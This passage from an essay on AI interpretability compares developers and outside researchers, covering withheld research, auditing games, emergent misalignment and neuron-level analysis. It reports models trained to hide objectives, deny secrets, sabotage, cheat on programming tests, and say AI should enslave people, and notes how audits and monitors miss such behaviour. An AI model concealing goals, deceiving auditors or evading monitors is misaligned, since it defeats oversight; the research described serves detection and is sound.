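Neither comparison would reveal papers that a company held back. In 2025 seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish studies of AI. The newspaper's report, which Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes, describes stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside others.

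That last group of papers matters most here because withholding them would cause the same distortion as the 5 missing drug trials. But the accounts come from anonymous scientists, some of whom had left the company, and don't include how many papers it stopped or whether any concerned interpretability. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as well as research that reflected badly on itself.

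Employment contracts can restrict people for longer than any embargo. Some Google DeepMind staff in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post investigation. Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed its terms for new ones. Staff want the clause removed from existing contracts too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes one who thinks the clause is meant "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it.

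A scientist who leaves an AI company for a university knows how the company's models work, and may be the person best placed to notice a mistake in its published explanations of them. If a clause in their old contract discourages them from pointing it out, they aren't fully independent of the company, even though they now work outside it.

Developers have also tried to control what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said much the same a few days later. Yet both companies sought significant control over publication in private talks, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer might take its secrets to another. A third person told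 Reuters that information that companies consider secret can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that it lets evaluators it has already worked with decide what to publish, but keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

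OpenAI's last point is a modest but useful safeguard. Readers who know that a company removed three pages on how a monitor failed can at least ask about them. Interpretability papers by a developer's own staff rarely include any such notice, and the safeguard doesn't cover papers that are never published.

### What academics stand to gain

Academics have their own incentives, including rewards for being first, which discourage replication. They also tend to choose questions they can answer with the models they have. A university group may study a small open-weight model because the work can be finished in a few months, then write as though the result held for language models in general.

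These incentives helped Meta, which wanted the experiments to come first. The academics could have begun with the paper that mapped what people saw on Facebook, whose lead author was an assistant professor who needed it to win tenure. But starting with the experiments gave the whole team a better chance of publishing quickly in *Science*, so that order suited many of them too.

Academics can also be biased against companies. Some on Meta's project had criticised Facebook for years, and Wagner told Hendrix that some had expected larger effects than they found. They published the small effects anyway. The teams had registered their designs in advance, which made it harder for either side to drop an unwelcome result. Interpretability researchers could similarly record, before they look inside a model, what they would expect to see if their explanation were wrong.

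The charities that fund mechanistic interpretability out of concern about AI catastrophe can also bias findings. A researcher who wants another grant from them has some reason to find danger, or to find that interpretability would help avert it.

Developers and academics are partly biased in the same direction. A company gains when an interpretability method seems to work because customers and regulators may trust its models more. A professor who invented the method gains citations. More university research could correct overly favorable claims about one company's model, yet leave both groups too optimistic about the methods they share. Researchers paid to repeat experiments regardless of the result are the most likely to correct that optimism, but few corporate or academic funders pay for this work.

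### When keeping a finding secret might be safer

Some people want interpretability findings kept private for safety rather than commercial reasons. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, wrote that he supported interpretability research but didn't think all of it should stay public. People who understand how a model works may also learn how to build a more powerful one, and if they publish, developers who take few precautions can use the discovery too. Soares encouraged researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance what AI can do.

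Potts's examples of interpretability leading to better models give this some support, since in Soares's view those successes illustrate the danger. But Potts defines interpretability broadly, so the examples are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability.

The argument also covers only some of what a company might want to hide. It could justify withholding a discovery that would make training much cheaper, but not a finding that Gemini performs worse than a rival or that an explanation the company published last year was wrong. A report that a safety monitor misses certain behaviour is a harder case, because publishing the details might help someone evade the monitor. Security researchers often deal with this problem by telling the maker first and publishing after a delay, which gives the maker time to fix the fault without letting it suppress the finding.

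Outsiders can't tell whether a developer withheld a paper for safety or to avoid embarrassment. A developer that wants people to believe it withheld papers for safety could let someone it doesn't employ read its unpublished interpretability results. That person could report each year how many results the company had held back and how many of those would have made it look bad, without publishing the results themselves.

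## Experiments on what access to a model's internals adds

A scientist with no conflict of interest may still be unable to explain a model without access to its internals. Researchers measure how much this access matters with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group looks for it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so it can check the second group's answer, which nobody can do for a commercial model with unknown flaws.

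### Four teams and one hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known of these games in 2025. They based the flaw on a real weakness in how developers train chatbots. During training, a second model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gives high scores for odd reasons, the chatbot may learn to give answers that earn those scores instead of helping the user.

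*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original model learned its objective. The model first trained on specially written documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or give a country's population in brackets. Further training taught it to act on these biases and resist questions about why it did so. Secrecy was part of the objective because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour.

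Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed despite extensive efforts.

Four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, through bad luck or lack of skill, the chance that it would be the team without access is one in four. This game could not have produced a more convincing result, since every team with access succeeded and the only team without it failed. With three teams of each kind, an equally clean split would happen by chance one time in 20, and with four of each, one time in 70.

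The result is still some evidence that access helps. If a team had a 90% chance of success with access and 10% without, this outcome would have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.9, or about 0.66. If every team had a 75% chance, with or without access, the probability would be 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11. The outcome is therefore about six times as likely under the first assumption. That should move an undecided reader towards thinking that access helps, but someone with good reason to doubt it could reasonably remain doubtful.

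Repeating the game with more people is difficult. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics, and auditors who have learned the answer can't play again. The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which was about deliberate underperformance, had the same limitation because it had only one team working blind, which isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

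### Internals or training data

The game also didn't test access to the weights separately from access to training data. The successful teams had the weights and some training data, and the unsuccessful team had neither. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that the success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data".

The training data would help because any team that found the planted documents could read about the biases in plain English. It might help less with an accidental fault, since nobody would have written thousands of documents describing it.

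Even the interpretability tools in the game depended on the data, because the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder partly on the planted documents. When Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, they used a ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. They found a feature that activated both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the planted documents, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects. They didn't run a new game, so it is unclear whether a team would have realised what the feature meant.

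The rebuilt model also shows how much the value of black-box access depends on the details of training. Marks and colleagues had found that when they asked the original model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant", about one response in nine contained information about the biases. A black-box team that thought of this, and had an interface that allowed it, might have made good progress. The same prompt almost never worked on the rebuilt model.

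Because human teams were scarce, Anthropic's researchers gave the original game to AI agents, which can start afresh on each attempt. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning.

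This experiment gives stronger evidence than the human game did that internals add something beyond the data, but it still tests only one planted objective. The researchers used the same game to develop and test the agents, so the success rates may be too high. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so the tools that helped them may not be the ones that would most help human auditors.

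### Testing tools on many models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained four models for each by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. The agent submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

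With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three most effective additions were all black-box tools. One gives the model raw text to continue, another has it write the user's next message, and the third supplies the first words of its reply. These tools made almost no difference when the agent wrote its own inputs, but when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of inputs for the tools, the agent's success rate rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively.

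The agent also tried five white-box tools. Their value depended heavily on how the model had been trained.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of the white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Text continuation with AI-written inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Copying good answers | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
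| Documents describing the behaviour | Learning from good and bad answers | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Example conversations | Copying good answers | Less than 1 point either way | Modest gain |
| Example conversations | Learning from good and bad answers | Down 3.8 points | Gain of 2.1 points at most |

Some white-box tools worked better on particular models than on average. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it revealed features about AI policy that prompted the agent to ask about the subject. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to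 people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped with these models, but asking the model to write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

More information could make the agent perform worse because it sometimes followed false leads or missed why a finding mattered. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the cheating. A more capable investigator might have got more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how tools are presented to agents may matter less as agents improve.

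An earlier experiment on secret-keeping gave a similar result. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to hint at a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction and a third to act as if it knew the user's sex. All three denied having any secret. A small AI auditor then had to guess what each one was hiding. When the researchers made a model begin its reply with words such as "My secret is", or write the user's side of the conversation, the auditor correctly guessed the coded instruction and the user's sex over 90% of the time. White-box tools usually helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of it.

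Planted flaws can make either kind of access look too useful. In a previous draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two kinds of secret-keeping models on very little besides their secrets. The training left such obvious traces in the activations that white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret word, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation. Black-box methods may look too useful for a different reason. Researchers train these models to keep quiet mainly when they speak as the assistant, and a model with a more deeply ingrained secret might not reveal it just because someone supplied its first few words.

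### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in open-weight models without planting any flaws. They gave the models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator identify unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

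These edits provided known answers for a test of interpretability tools. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also examine the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. None of these predictors did better than one that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

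The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

The predictors could only read activations. Researchers normally test a causal explanation by changing activations, as in the Dallas example, so the experiment doesn't show that white-box access is useless for finding causes. It does show that a black-box experiment can be the better choice when a behaviour is simple and easy to repeat. Each investigation cost one or two dollars. In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be easier to recognise in activations,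 but they add that failure on the simple cases is not encouraging.

Part of the problem is that today's tools don't extract everything the activations contain. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested ways to detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A probe could detect this from the activations, but monitors that read English descriptions of the same activations recovered little of this information. With better tools, an outsider may therefore learn more from the same access.

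### Are black-box audits enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before any of these experiments, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their main reason was that querying a model can't rule out a failure, whereas someone who understood its internal computation could predict its behaviour for whole classes of inputs. They also pointed out that a developer who knows what a black-box test contains can train the model to pass it without correcting the underlying flaw.

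Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's weights helps auditors find attacks, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for such inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error. Some of the inputs found this way are strings of nonsense that a person would be very unlikely to try. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data and documentation too, because these can help them choose better tests.

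The experiments support the request for training data fairly well, although a game with planted documents probably exaggerates how useful the data is. They give less support to the idea that interpretability tools help auditors find hidden behaviour. In AuditBench and the secret-keeping experiment, well-designed black-box tools did better than interpretability tools.

But neither experiment included the attacks that Casper and colleagues describe, or retraining a model to bring back suppressed behaviour. Nor did any of the comparisons test their main and strongest argument for white-box access, that it helps auditors rule failures out. To test it, researchers would have to give auditors many models, some with no planted flaw, and see whether the auditors with white-box access were more often right when they declared a model safe.

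Outsiders can also get part of the benefit without access. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who had developed them on an open-weight model and then tried them on the closed ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results have the advantage of showing how the system would behave in use. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, which leaves open the possibility that some audits need more.

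How much access to a model's internals adds depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many of a model's layers they could see and how many queries they could make. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than seeing inside the model when the task was to measure whether it treated two groups differently. Seeing one layer of activations was crucial for detecting lies by four large open-weight models, but seeing more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

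Access was decisive in a third task, detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. But it matters particularly to independent researchers, because a developer's own staff don't usually have to worry that their employer is giving them false answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over queries and access to activations. A company that won't reveal activations might offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries would be a poor substitute for an auditor checking whether the company was honest.

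### Access compared with being the developer

All these experiments measure the value of access, which a developer could give to outsiders, rather than the value of being the developer. In the 2025 game, the investigators did not know what the model's makers had trained it to do. The three successful teams needed weights and data, which an outside group could also have used. AuditBench and the secret-keeping experiment used open-weight models, and researchers from universities in Freiburg, Warsaw and Oxford worked on those two projects alongside people from Anthropic.

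Anthropic has also tested its own auditing process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. A random guess at which three of the five were saboteurs would be right one time in ten. The result suggests that the company's checks can catch an obvious saboteur. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are better than outsiders at this, because no outside team examined the same models.

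Developers may well have an advantage that auditing games deliberately remove. The people who trained a model remember what they changed and which problems they have seen before, which could help them guess the cause of a new fault. To measure that advantage, researchers would need to find a fault that arose by accident and give the developer's staff and an outside team the same files, records and time. A developer could start with a fault its staff have already explained, give outsiders the same material, and see whether they reach the same explanation.

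## Three findings that passed between developers and outsiders

No one seems to have compared developers and outsiders in this way. But the two groups have often taken turns working on the same ideas, so the history of a few well-known findings gives some idea of what each group contributed. That history is most complete for sparse autoencoders, for a training effect called emergent misalignment, and for circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas example.

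### Sparse autoencoders

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a small London company, reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover features they had planted in artificial data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others, working mostly through non-profits, tried the method on two open-weight language models with 70 million and 410 million weights. Another AI model wrote a label for each feature, then tried to predict from the label when the feature would switch on. Its predictions were more accurate for these features than for single neurons.

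About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had split the 512 neurons in their own tiny model into more than 4,000 features. One of the researchers scored how well a single idea explained each neuron or feature, without knowing which was which. On a scale that went up to 14, the median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

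Neither group had used a commercial model, so either could have done the other's work. Researchers then wanted to know whether the method worked on large models. In May 2024, Anthropic's staff trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and in June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Outsiders could not have done either, because only the companies had those models' activations.

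Gao's team also published the damaging GPT-4 result described earlier, a loss equivalent to nine-tenths of the computing power used in training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that most papers reported such losses on a scale that made them look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 wipes out the benefit of far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but the two look equally bad on that scale. Gao replied that he basically agreed.

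Google DeepMind then made it much cheaper for outsiders to run their own tests. In the summer of 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Training the autoencoders took about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model. Few university groups could have afforded to do this themselves.

Stanford researchers, including Christopher Potts, tested these autoencoders in *AxBench* (January 2025), which compares ways of detecting a concept in a text and of making a model write about it. Asking the model to write about the concept worked better than any other method, including the autoencoders. The autoencoders were also worse at detection than a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

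The same month, Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained autoencoders on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automatic test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Some of the structure an autoencoder finds may therefore come from the model's input text, and a readable label is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

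*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoder features made better probes than ordinary activations. The researchers used 113 datasets and concentrated on difficult conditions, such as very few examples or many wrong labels, where a small set of meaningful features ought to help. The features didn't consistently beat simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. The team came from MIT and Google DeepMind, so this was partly a developer's test of a method it had promoted.

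In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported their own attempt to use autoencoders for a practical task. They wanted to detect when a user was asking Gemma 2 for help with something harmful, even if the user had added a jailbreak, wording meant to get around the model's refusals. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

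An ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new prompts. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could fit them, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, it also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information that the probe uses.

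They also found that the usual way of scoring autoencoders, which averages how easy randomly chosen features are to interpret, can mislead because it ignores how often each feature is active. Suppose 99 features are clear and each switches on once in every 1,000 words, while one is incomprehensible and switches on 500 times. Then 99% of the features are clear, but the incomprehensible one accounts for 500 of the 599 activations, or 83%. So they also tried weighting each feature by how often it is active.

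The autoencoder did help with one thing, which was finding irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the training data, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the detectors. Even for this, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools. Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental work on autoencoders lower priority, although it kept the tool and said that others should still work on it. Joshua Engels, one of the lead researchers on the MIT study, was a co-author when Smith and the rest of the team announced their wider change of strategy that December.

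By late 2026, few people expect sparse autoencoders to make large models transparent, but many still use them to look for clues. Anthropic's researchers continue to build on them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two leaders of Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, describe moving from autoencoders to studying the geometric structure of activations. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* instead describes training networks to be easier to interpret, by giving each neuron only a few dozen connections rather than thousands. For simple behaviours, these networks contain small circuits that researchers can understand. But those circuits don't explain ordinary models, so a sparse network would have to replace the model people use.

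### Emergent misalignment

Outsiders can also discover something about a closed model that its developer didn't know. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them at non-profits and universities, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised dictators, gave dangerous advice and said that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

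The researchers then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code to teach a computer security class. A model trained on the same code with these new requests didn't become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore couldn't be the cause, and what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions seemed to matter. The team produced a weaker version of the effect in an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

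None of this required GPT-4o's weights, but explaining the effect inside GPT-4o did. OpenAI researchers published an explanation in June 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, measured how active each feature was before and after the training that made the model misaligned, and examined the features whose activity had risen most. One, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the original training text. Strengthening it in the normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to make it behave well again.

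Within three months of Google DeepMind's disappointing results, OpenAI had used an autoencoder to help explain a surprising behaviour in a commercial model. The two results are compatible because Google DeepMind already knew what it wanted to detect and could train a probe for it, whereas OpenAI had to find out which of a very large number of features had changed. OpenAI also ran experiments that outsiders couldn't have run on its systems, showing that the behaviour could arise when it trained a reasoning model by rewarding bad answers, and in models that had not yet had safety training.

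Outside researchers didn't have to wait for OpenAI to explain the general effect. The same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which showed how to produce it in open-weight models with little compute. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights, 1/64 the size of the open model Betley's team had used. In a companion paper, they subtracted the average activations for good answers from the average for misaligned ones to get a single direction. Removing it suppressed most of the misalignment, even in models trained on a different kind of bad advice.

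Soligo was at Imperial College London, and two of the other researchers worked for Google DeepMind. They needed white-box access only to models that anyone could download. Others could now study the effect on ordinary university equipment. For instance, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of misaligned open-weight models with those of the originals and used the differences to help an auditor find what a model had learned. They did this work at Anthropic, one of them through its fellowship programme.

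Outsiders found a similar explanation in other models. This does not confirm OpenAI's explanation, because nobody outside the company can check whether the "toxic persona" feature does in GPT-4o what OpenAI says it does.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing began as a method for a closed model, but one of its main components, the transcoder, came from students. A language model has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each word. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky of Yale, Philippe Chlenski of Columbia and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda trained transcoders on small open-weight models. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Researchers can use it in place of the layer and follow a computation through features that people can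 understand.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers applied a version of this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the MLP layers with transcoder features and held the attention fixed at the values it had for one question. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and its connection to "Texas" has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 2 to "Texas". The researchers drew all the important contributions as a graph running from the words of the question to the answer, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoder had missed. They then tested the graph by suppressing some of the features in the original model.

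The company reported that its researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they needed a few hours to understand the graph even for short prompts. The graphs also did not explain why the model attended to one word and not another, because the researchers held attention fixed.

In May 2025, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open version of the tools with Decode Research, a non-profit that hosts them on a public website. This version ran on small open-weight models from Google and Meta. For Google's model, it used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, so outsiders were combining work that two competing developers had released. In August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research jointly published what they had learned from trying the method on several models.

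Individuals have tried similar work. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaced both the attention and MLP components of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with transcoders that used roughly 10 to 20 features for each word. Some of the transcoders were meant to explain the attention pattern itself, which Anthropic's original graphs took as given. GPT-2 is far from a current commercial system, but the project shows that someone without a laboratory can work on a known weakness of a developer's method.

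Anthropic has also gone back to a tiny model to investigate a problem it noticed in Claude. Many pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were strongly connected but never active at the same time, even over millions of words. Anthropic suggested that these connections were an accidental result of packing many features into limited space, but it had no further evidence. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model to measure how much each of these connections affected the output and whether it helped. A university could have done this experiment, though only Anthropic could have seen the problem in Claude that prompted it.

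Researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised a more basic challenge in November 2025. They showed that circuits made of a model's own neurons could be small and still account faithfully for what the model did. If that holds generally, researchers may not need to train millions of transcoder features before tracing a circuit.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The field had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence for this. He had helped produce some of it at OpenAI, where he and Chris Olah studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1.

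The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. Another example was a car detector that seemed to store its information among dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata says that no later neuron does this, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. When he retrained the network with modern improvements to its design, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

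He thinks many neurons that appear to have several functions started with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common.

Cammarata's boldest figures are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. From preliminary checks, he estimates that about 90% of these directions had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

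Some researchers were thrilled, but MIT Technology Review also quoted critics, whom *Media Monitor* paraphrases. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

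Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A person could label 90% of a model's neurons correctly and still understand very little of what the model does, because its behavior depends on how huge numbers of neurons combine. Cammarata says the importance of these combinations is an open question.

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the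 neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier than picking out the right passage from several similar ones. In a more demanding test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Outsiders published a test of the first result within 18 days. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, measured how many neurons 23 open-weight models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share, which fits Goodfire's claim. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose about twentyfold, from 14,000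 to 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone would have to make sense of 286,000 descriptions for a single token.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure for its own model depended on what it counted. Goodfire had left one expert, which is always switched on, untouched. If that expert's neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When the researchers ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12%. None of this tests Cammarata's figure of 90%, which is about what neurons mean. They say they are working on that.

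Some of the support for Cammarata came from inside a developer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking and one about the Bible, but both times it made the model more likely to write "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But when they used neurons to detect harmful text, these usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as autoencoder features had at Google DeepMind.

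Three months earlier, Turner and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had started from the usual view that neurons contribute to several features at once. So the disagreement isn't between developers and outsiders. It may also be narrower than it looks. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack concepts together in the channel that carries information between layers, but not in the MLP neurons. If so, researchers could read the neurons individually but would still need other methods for the channel.

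Goodfire has a commercial interest in persuading people that models are easier to understand than they thought. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This commercial interest is a reason to test the claims, and the open-weight models make that possible. No one has published such a test on a leading closed model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters, who admires the work, regrets that nobody outside the developers knows whether it applies to those models, but expects that at least some of it does.

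### Ideas, scale and criticism

| | Where the idea came from | Who applied it to closed models | Who tested or challenged it |
|---|---|---|---|
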